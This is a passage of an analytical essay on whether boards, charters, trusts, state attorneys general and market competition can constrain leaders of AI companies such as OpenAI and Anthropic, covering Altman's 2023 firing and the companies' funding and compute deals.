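Altman disputes some of the incidents and says he does not remember others. Speaking to Farrow and Marantz, he attributed much of the rest to his tendency to avoid conflict and try to please people, to having changed over time, and to the need to adapt to a fast-moving field. Farrow found much of this believable and thinks Altman often means what he says when he says it.

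People on a call shortly after Altman's firing told the magazine that when the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying this.

If his explanation is right, "dishonest" may be too harsh a word, and fraud would be harder to prove. But overseers have nearly the same problem with any leader whose statements are unreliable, whether or not he means to mislead them. If a chief executive tells the safety team that a launch can wait and tells the sales team that it can't, he has misinformed one of them even if he was sincere both times.

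The remedy depends on whether the leader intends to deceive. A leader who tells people what they want to hear might do much better if a colleague wrote down each commitment and circulated it, but one who deceives deliberately would look for ways around the written record.

### The accusers' interests

Several of Altman's accusers now compete with him. Amodei runs Anthropic, Musk owns xAI through SpaceX, and Murati and Sutskever founded AI companies after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after Altman's firing, the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over leadership of OpenAI. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive.

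Rivals have spread false or unsupported stories. Farrow and Marantz spent months looking into damaging claims about Altman's personal life and found no evidence for them. Farrow said the opponents promoting these claims included intermediaries of Musk, some of whom Musk had paid. He thought the stories distracted from criticism that was much better supported.

Rivalry does not explain all of the testimony. Toner and McCauley did not leave to run competing companies. Sutskever wrote his memo while working at OpenAI and still had a financial interest in the company when he testified, so he stood to lose money if his evidence damaged it. He was also "very unhappy" about the idea of merging with Anthropic. Murati sent Altman written criticism in September 2022, two years before she left, but the published passages are about panic and lack of focus, not lying.

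A more serious problem is that the accusers relied on one another. Sutskever's memo repeated a claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the startup incubator Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never asked Lightcap about it, or Kwon about the disputed safety review. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is, although he had not learned any facts that changed his view. He also called the process that led to the firing rushed.

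The eight critical witnesses therefore do not provide eight independent observations. The accusation about the safety review rests mainly on Murati's word, and accounts of it conflict. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Sutskever's deposition suggests that Murati was talking about this model, but she testified that she made sure it went through the safety board. Her account is more believable because she was there, and it is less damaging to Altman.

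The same standard has to apply to Altman's main accuser, Elon Musk. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* describes OpenAI's lawyer producing documents that contradicted Musk's testimony. In a separate case, a jury found that Musk had defrauded Twitter investors during his $44 billion purchase of the company. The judge thought it "readily apparent" that he was liable for two false statements, according to Law360's *Musk Fights Uphill To Toss Fraud Verdict Of Twitter Buyout*. Musk is appealing the order that mostly upheld the verdict, as Mealey's' *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026) reports. The OpenAI jury, by contrast, made no finding about Altman's honesty. If dishonesty is a reason to keep someone from controlling frontier AI, handing OpenAI to Musk would not have solved the problem.

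### Whether other executives are any different

Many successful executives tell different people different things, which Farrow called an extraordinarily useful skill in business. Sutskever testified that it would be very hard for "someone who would be described as a saint" to end up in charge of human-level AI, and compared choosing a leader to choosing between politicians.

This may be a fair defence of Altman as a person, but it makes the danger greater. If the people who rise to the top of AI companies tend to be persuasive and somewhat unreliable, boards and regulators should expect to deal with such people at every developer. Anthropic's and Google's directors would need to know whether they could tell if their own leaders were misleading them, which evidence about Altman does not show.

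Altman also recruited people by promising something better than normal business behaviour. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI presented itself as the safety-minded alternative to Google, and that Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. When they asked Altman whether running an AI company demanded unusual integrity, he first replied that many businesses could have a huge impact on society. He later sent a statement saying that it did demand "a heightened level of integrity", so by his own account the ordinary standard is too low.

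### Character and structure

Some people think the argument about Altman's character misses the point, because an honest leader with the same power would also be dangerous. Altman made a similar point when he testified that OpenAI's founders did not want any one person to control human-level AI, "no matter how good their intents are". He recalled that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. According to Altman, Musk had also said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so.

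An honest leader can still make mistakes, but others can catch them more easily. Suppose a chief executive wrongly believes that a model is safe. If she shows the board the full test results, a director might notice that nobody tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If she shows them only a reassuring summary, the director can't see that the test is missing. Dishonesty therefore makes it harder to correct ordinary errors as well as abuses of power.

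Marcus argues for outside review of Altman's decisions. The reviewers would need information that the chief executive did not control, for instance from independent auditors or from staff who could speak without losing their jobs. Murati could check what Altman told her about the safety review because she worked with Kwon and could ask him. A regulator with no access to the staff would have had only Altman's answer.

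## When boards, charters and promises bind a company

Overseers who learn the truth still need the power and the will to act on it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors thought they knew enough about Sam Altman to dismiss him, and they had the legal right to do so, but he was back within days. Developers also limit themselves through charters, trusts and published promises, several of which have proved weaker in practice than on paper.

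A binding constraint is a rule that someone other than the person it limits can and will enforce. Three questions help to identify one:

1. Who can enforce it? A promise to benefit humanity gives nobody in particular the right to go to court.
2. What would they lose by enforcing it? A director who owns shares loses money by blocking a profitable product.
3. Can the company rewrite it? If executives can amend a safety policy whenever they like, it describes what they intend today and guarantees little about next year.

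A bank loan binds the borrower because the bank can sue, it recovers money by suing, and the borrower cannot change the interest rate. AI companies' commitments to the public rarely bind them as firmly.

### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had unusually strong powers in 2023. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, explains that most directors had no financial stake in the business and that their main duty was to ensure safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines at least as smart as humans. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and it could declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology.

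On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. He told the New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, that he was on calls for more than twelve hours a day.

The staff had the most leverage. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, made the threat credible by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. While he was gone, it was in doubt whether employees could go ahead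 with a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

Altman returned after four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The designers of this board chose directors who held no shares, so that enforcement would not cost them money. But enforcement could still cause the company to collapse. A board with a duty to humanity might in principle accept that collapse if it thought the company was dangerous. In this case, though, the researchers would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, an ordinary company whose directors had no such duty, so holding out would probably have destroyed the oversight the board was trying to protect.

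The episode was an imperfect test of whether a board can bind a company. The directors gave staff and investors almost no evidence for their decision, and Sutskever himself later called the process rushed. A board that had prepared its case, warned Microsoft and lined up a respected successor might have won. Employees also had money at stake in the share sale, so their letter doesn't prove they had examined the board's complaints and rejected them. But the directors had full legal authority, and their decision was still reversed within a week.

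Altman had earlier accepted a much less formal limit. According to the New Yorker, when he became chief executive he agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. All three men confirmed the pact existed, although Altman disputed the magazine's description of it and Brockman called it informal. The board was alarmed to learn that its chief executive had, in effect, appointed a shadow board. The pact had no effect in 2023 because Sutskever wanted Altman to leave but Brockman did not.

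### What the review published

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's firing, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its authority and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety.

The issues of trust and safety overlapped, because the directors did not trust Altman to tell them, among other things, whether products had gone through safety review.

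OpenAI released no full report of the investigation. Many current and former employees told the New Yorker that this shocked them. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this claim "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members thought the continuing doubts might make another investigation necessary. thezvi calls the original one "mostly fake". That may be unfair to the lawyers, but outsiders can't judge their work from a summary their client published.

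### The promise to help a safer rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was meant to avoid a last-minute race in which developers skipped safety work.

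In 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating its first investment from Microsoft, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, ranked this "merge-and-assist" clause first in a list of safety demands. By the account thezvi quotes, Altman agreed to preserve it. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

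Amodei thought the veto had betrayed "eighty per cent of the charter". That seems somewhat high, since OpenAI could still have dropped out of a race and shared its research without merging. But to merge, which was the fullest kind of help, OpenAI now needed permission from an investor that stood to lose a great deal by agreeing.

Even without Microsoft's veto, the clause would have bound OpenAI very loosely. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close to AGI, and nobody, including the rival, can demand its help. With conditions this vague, OpenAI may never have to act on the promise. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", and the New Yorker suggested that this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to stop competing. That argument is not very strong, because the clause requires another project to be close to success and Altman had not named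 one.

### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems smarter than humans. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, which could have been worth more than a billion dollars. Leike later called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool".

Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that the team actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

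The two percentages may be shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, and its total supply was growing, so the promised amount would have been a shrinking share of the whole. This could explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow at least tenfold in the roughly ten months the team existed. Leike resigned in protest in May 2024, writing that his team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

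Salib, a law professor, considers two innocent explanations for why OpenAI closed the team. It might have solved the problem, or concluded that its systems would never be dangerous enough to need the team. He finds neither plausible, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to other prestigious work at OpenAI but left instead. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to close such a team within a year of calling the problem existential, even if people at the company honestly disagreed about the risk. His argument supports the view that OpenAI's priorities had changed, but it is weaker evidence about how much compute the team received.

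Nobody outside OpenAI could have enforced its pledge of compute to the team. The team's leaders had no contract for the chips, and the public had no way to measure who was using them. The only real penalty Leike could impose was to quit, and doing so did not get the team its compute.

### OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation

OpenAI originally wanted to go further and end the nonprofit's control of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities. After more than a year of review, they agreed not to object to a different plan.

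Under that plan, completed in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides for the nonprofit to keep control, and Stokel-Walker reports that this includes the right to appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

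Before the reorganisation, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own, but now an independent panel must verify the declaration. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first.

The foundation formally controls the business, but in April 2026 all but one of its directors also sat on the business's board. To overrule the company, most of them would have to overrule a board they serve on. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since no one had seen it impose its values on the business. That may be overstated, because the 2023 board did try. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, considers the new terms stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals but thinks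 it is hard for directors who serve on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The attorneys general had foreseen the problem and required the foundation to have at least two directors from outside the company's board within a year. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was already one. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, joined the foundation in September 2026, a month before the deadline, and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Neither man has to defend decisions he made as a director of the business. The chief executive or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe to release, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in.

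The attorneys general may be the strongest constraint on OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), from a group of critics of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. The group considers the most important one to be the requirement that directors think only about OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* explains that the foundation's directors must also check in with the two offices twice a year, and senior people from the business must do so every quarter. The foundation has to give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its powers, and the states can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms.

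An attorney general does not own OpenAI shares or depend on its staff, and OpenAI cannot rewrite the agreement alone. In those respects the agreement looks much more like the bank loan than the compute pledge does. But attorneys general are elected politicians with many other cases, they know mostly what the company tells them at those check-ins, and a lawsuit takes far longer than a product launch. No court has yet decided whether to stop a release because directors had thought about profit.

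### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Amodei and others who left OpenAI designed Anthropic to avoid some of these problems. It too is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI. They have wide discretion in doing so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike the balance, so members of the public cannot. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly".

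Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to elect a growing number of directors. It can now choose four of the seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors.

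The company's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its founders a different kind of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and belongs to a company the seven co-founders own together. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that this is enough to elect the other three directors. Buyers of ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%, so they can't outvote the founders even if they all agree. Amodei reportedly owns only about 2% of the company (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*).

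No founder can use the founders' share alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, and that it lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

So the trustees can enforce Anthropic's mission, but only by choosing directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, could not find an explicit rule giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders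 had helped pick the first trustees.

The trust has also not always held its majority on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found in early October that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. He could have used this power to decide whether to release a model, but not to save his own job, because the rule excluded votes in which he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat.

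The company can also change the arrangement, though not easily. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They could apparently do so by voting, whereas the founders' allies and the staff at OpenAI had to threaten to wreck the company to get their way.

If the trustees decided to remove Amodei, they could install four directors willing to dismiss him, and they would lose no money by doing so. But the founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes, and the workforce might side with him. If the founders left and gave up their places in the group, their special share would lapse. The trust would then be much more powerful, but over a company that had just lost its leaders. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic without a general vote, and both supply it with compute. Microsoft had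 no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has put pressure on Anthropic.

Nobody has tried any of this. The trust has not publicly fought the founders over anything important, so its record doesn't show whether it would win.

Independent boards that are hard to remove also have critics. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it left the brand an independent board to protect its social mission. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of its market value in the months after a political dispute over the brand in 2021, though other factors may have contributed. The law professor Jesse Fried complained that the board's members could do "whatever they wanted" to Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed". Yet Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive and merely informed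 the independent board. The case offers little encouragement to either supporters or critics of such boards, because the board could antagonize the owner but could not protect the brand's chief executive.

### Founder voting control at other developers

Meta and Alphabet have no equivalent of the trust or the foundation. Their founders hold special shares that carry ten votes each. According to the companies' recent annual statements to shareholders, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, although he owns only around 13% of the company, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes at Alphabet. Elon Musk's AI company is now part of SpaceX. Before the merger, SpaceX reported in filings with the American communications regulator that Musk held nearly four-fifths of its votes and less than half of its equity.

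Directors at these companies can legally dismiss a chief executive. But a founder who holds most of the votes can replace the directors, so a director who tries this is likely to fail and be replaced. Minority shareholders can sue a founder who cheats them, but they would have trouble suing him for releasing a profitable model that endangered other people.

Investors have shown little sign of refusing such terms. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures suggest that shareholders will seldom punish founder control, but they don't prove that it improves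 results, because founders of unusually promising companies can probably demand more control.

Judged by voting rights, Anthropic's founders are more constrained than Zuckerberg, since they cannot choose most of their board. But Altman had no controlling block of votes when OpenAI's board fired him in 2023, and he still returned as chief executive. Voting control is good evidence that a leader is hard to remove, but a leader may be hard to remove without it.

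### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, and that measures this demanding should apply to the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its securities filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it still won't slow down alone.

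The old commitment was weak by all three tests. Outsiders had no right to enforce it. A director or employee who insisted on a pause would have risked the company's revenue and the value of their own shares. Anthropic could also amend the policy, and it did. California now penalises developers that violate their published safety plans but lets them change the plans, as an AI watchdog's founder explained to Fortune (2026).

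The change became one of the main charges in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised and published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement ends by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urging people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories six days after publication. The signatories include safety researchers, people who want AI built as fast as possible, and Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts and on who holds control in situations a contract doesn't cover.

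According to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) while selling it to investors as an advantage. The Center also accuses the company of weakening its scaling policy and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The first accusation has good support. Anthropic's filing warns that the company will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, and Mowshowitz, who did not write for the Center, reads this as the core of the business plan. The second accusation is right that Anthropic dropped the commitment, but the word "quietly" is harder to defend, because Anthropic published the new policy and gave its reasons.

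Signatures from many eminent people are weak evidence about a company's internal controls, and a few of the signatories have competing businesses, including a co-founder of Musk's xAI. The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic on the grounds that it alone benefits commercially from a reputation for safety. That is a fair reason to hold Anthropic to its word, but it does not make Meta or Google safer, or mean that customers should move to a developer with fewer commitments.

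### Whether promises should bend when rivals will not match them

Anthropic's defence deserves serious consideration because OpenAI has made a similar one. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Suppose the most careful developer is three months ahead and pauses for six. Its rivals overtake it after three months and carry on. At the end of the pause, the most advanced model is about as powerful as it would have been anyway, and a less careful company controls it. The careful company has also lost customers, staff and influence over regulation. If its lead were two years, it would lose much less by pausing for six months, and the pause would delay the dangerous systems by most of that time. Leads at the frontier have recently lasted weeks or months, which currently supports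 the defence.

However, every developer can use the same reasoning, regarding itself as careful and its rivals as reckless, and if they all do, none of them ever pauses. Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made its promise. It might reply that it had hoped other developers would make similar promises and governments would require them, and that it was reasonable to reconsider when they didn't. That is a decent reply to the charge of bad faith, but it does little for an employee who joined, or a customer who chose Anthropic, because the company had said it would stop even if stopping was expensive.

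OpenAI wrote its merge-and-assist clause to solve this problem. A developer that joins the leader removes one competitor and adds its researchers to the safety effort, so it gains something by giving up the race. The clause did not bind OpenAI because the company kept the right to decide when it applied. A company could fix this flaw without making the promise rigid.

A developer could, for example, promise to pause unless its rivals were pressing ahead without safeguards, and let someone else decide whether that exception applied. The decision could go to trustees who own no shares, or to a state attorney general given 21 days' notice. They might well agree with the executives and waive the pause, but the executives would first have to show them the evidence, and the people deciding would not profit from carrying on.

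## How costs, capital and customers can protect the leading firms

If a company's directors can't restrain its leader, a competitor still might by taking its customers, but only if competitors can enter the market and survive there. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, calls a market contestable when firms can enter and leave it fairly easily, and thinks commercial AI is likely to become less competitive over time. Corrigan's example of a protected company is AT&T, which invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but held them back for fear that they would undermine its existing business.

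Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra studied entry into the AI market in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), summarised in INET's *Neural Network Effects*. In October 2024 they found fierce competition, with 14 companies offering models better than the original GPT-4. But they also found that costs and customer habits could eventually leave one or a few firms in control of the market. Two years later, some parts of their theory have held up better than others.

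### Fixed costs

Much of what developers spend before the first sale is a fixed cost, which stays the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose it costs $10 billion a year to develop a competitive model. An established firm with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each of them, while an entrant with 5 million has to recover $2,000. Suppose also that, at either firm, each customer pays $200 a year and costs $50 a year to serve. The established firm makes a profit of $5 billion a year and the entrant loses $9.25 billion.

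At that price, the entrant needs about 67 million customers to break even. If the market has 105 million customers, only one firm can be that large. At a price of $250, a firm would need 50 million, so two could survive. The number of competitors a market can support therefore depends on both development costs and what customers will pay.

The entrant could avoid some of the cost in three ways:

- **Renting compute.** Suppose $8 billion of the $10 billion is the yearly cost of owning a data centre, and the entrant needs one for only three months. Renting might cost it $3 billion, including a 50% premium for the short contract.
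- **Cheaper methods.** Researchers might find a way to train an equally good model for a tenth of the cost.
- **Copying.** Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, point out that information costs almost nothing to copy and that AI developers try to train on the outputs of leading models. An entrant could also start from an open-weight model. Suppose either approach cuts its development cost to $500 million.

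| Entrant's approach | Yearly development cost | Cost per customer, with 5 million | Customers needed at a price of $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the full cost | $10 billion | $2,000 | 67 million |
| Rents compute for three months | $5 billion | $1,000 | 33 million |
| Uses cheaper methods | $1 billion | $200 | 6.7 million |
| Copies | $0.5 billion | $100 | 3.3 million |

With 5 million customers, only the copier makes money. The established firm could cut its price to $150, where both firms would just break even. It could also charge less for a while and cover its losses from savings. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the largest technology companies can absorb short-term losses that would put a smaller firm out of business.

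Cheaper methods may help the entrant only briefly. The established firm can use them too, and if it spends the savings on a better model, the entrant will again need $10 billion to compete for customers who want the best. The entrant will have matched last year's standard for a tenth of what it cost then, which is useful but still leaves it behind.

Copying is also limited because the copier has to wait for something to copy. If copying became quick and perfect, nobody could recover the $10 billion. Vincent and colleagues argue that companies can earn a return on information only by restricting its spread. A developer that fears copying therefore has a commercial reason to keep its best model for internal use, where neither rivals nor the public can examine it.

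Anthropic's accounts resemble those of the established firm in the example. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, uses the same filing but puts the whole compute bill lower, at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion. On either account, Anthropic spent at least two and a half times as much on developing models as on running them for customers. A year earlier, its compute bill was about twice its revenue, so it has benefited greatly from spreading its costs over more sales.

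The example probably exaggerates the advantage of size in one respect. Korinek and Vipra described the cost of running a finished model as relatively low, but developers now sell models that can work much longer on hard tasks, at a much higher cost per task. Large and small firms both face costs that rise with use, and as these costs make up more of the total, a small entrant's disadvantage shrinks.

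### Chips, electricity and capital

An entrant with enough money may still struggle to find chips and electricity. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic buys some of its compute under short-term commitments, and that the company says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Companies that reserved capacity years ago pay less, and their reservations may leave less for everyone else.

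Electricity can be just as hard to get. Marciniak describes how Ireland's regulator adopted a new policy for connecting data centres because their fast-growing demand was affecting the security of the electricity system. A shortage of grid capacity has also been delaying new housing in parts of London where data centres compete for power. A company that already has a grid connection can keep running its data centres while newcomers wait for theirs.

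The established companies are also spending at a rate that few others could match. West (2026) told a Senate committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and that they expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. *After the AI Crash* (2026) counts over 3,000 data centres that companies are building or planning in the United States.

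Anthropic's updated filing of 2 November 2026 shows in unusual detail what an independent developer needs. Nolan reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. But it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term compute, and also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

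Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion is much less alarming than it looks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), $21.9 billion of expense came from changes in the value of financial instruments, mostly notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable because Anthropic's value rose, and accounting rules count that increase as an expense.

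Anthropic has agreed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half falls due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $214 billion of the total is in contracts that can be cancelled or have unmet conditions. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts.

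The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within a year. Anthropic can afford that, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November, Anthropic (2026) offered 956 million shares at $83 each, worth about $79 billion before fees. Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

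Mowshowitz calculates that before its listing Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. The unspent money probably helps it negotiate, because suppliers have more reason to reserve capacity for a customer that can clearly pay. A start-up with an equally good research team but only $1 billion in the bank could not credibly promise to spend $100 billion.

These barriers have not always kept newcomers out. Anthropic was a start-up in 2021, and it raised enough money to overtake much larger companies. However, it entered when frontier models cost far less to train. Korinek and Vipra estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years. If that growth continued, a newcomer that spent a year raising money to match the leaders' compute would then need four times as much. But individual leading models do not follow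 this average closely. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 took far less compute to train than Grok 4 and still slightly outscored it.

### Ties between developers and cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short, and that what they learn about its business "could inform their competitive strategies".

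According to Zinner, Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft and $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach.

Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with chips, also invest in it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute contracts. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and offers up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of compute capacity. Both companies have therefore partly financed the growth of their own customer.

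A new developer without a cloud company as a partner has to find money and computing power elsewhere. A new cloud company has trouble finding customers, because the biggest ones have already promised much of their spending to its rivals. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* draws on a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission staff report to argue that these partnerships with cloud companies bind promising developers to "the very firms they might otherwise displace".

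That may overstate how much control the cloud companies have, since they also depend on the developers. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) reports that Microsoft made $24.1 billion in sales to OpenAI in the year to June 2026, more than half of its AI revenue by outside estimates. Microsoft would therefore lose a great deal by cutting OpenAI off. Anthropic has also spent years building software that moves its work between suppliers' chips, so that no single supplier can easily force terms on it.

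Anthropic even rents compute from a rival developer, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with it by 2029. Anthropic expects the payments to reach $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, well above the monthly average of about $1.9 billion that it spent on all its compute in the second quarter. After the initial terms end in early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI could then take away a large part of Anthropic's compute whenever it chose, though it would have to find another customer or use the chips itself.

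The deal also shows one way model development can become more concentrated without a merger. A developer whose models have fallen behind may earn more by renting its chips to a leader than by using them to catch up.

Anthropic wants to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the equipment for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion. This could make it more independent, but few newcomers could afford a similar plan.

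### Users, distribution and switching

Customers can protect a leading firm by giving it data that improves its models. When a programmer rejects a model's suggestion and writes something else, the developer may be able to use the correction to improve the next model. Korinek and Vipra call this a data feedback loop, in which better models attract more users, whose data improves the models further. They list it among the forces that could concentrate the market, even though network effects are weaker in AI than in social media. Unlike a social network, a good chatbot is useful even if only one person uses it.

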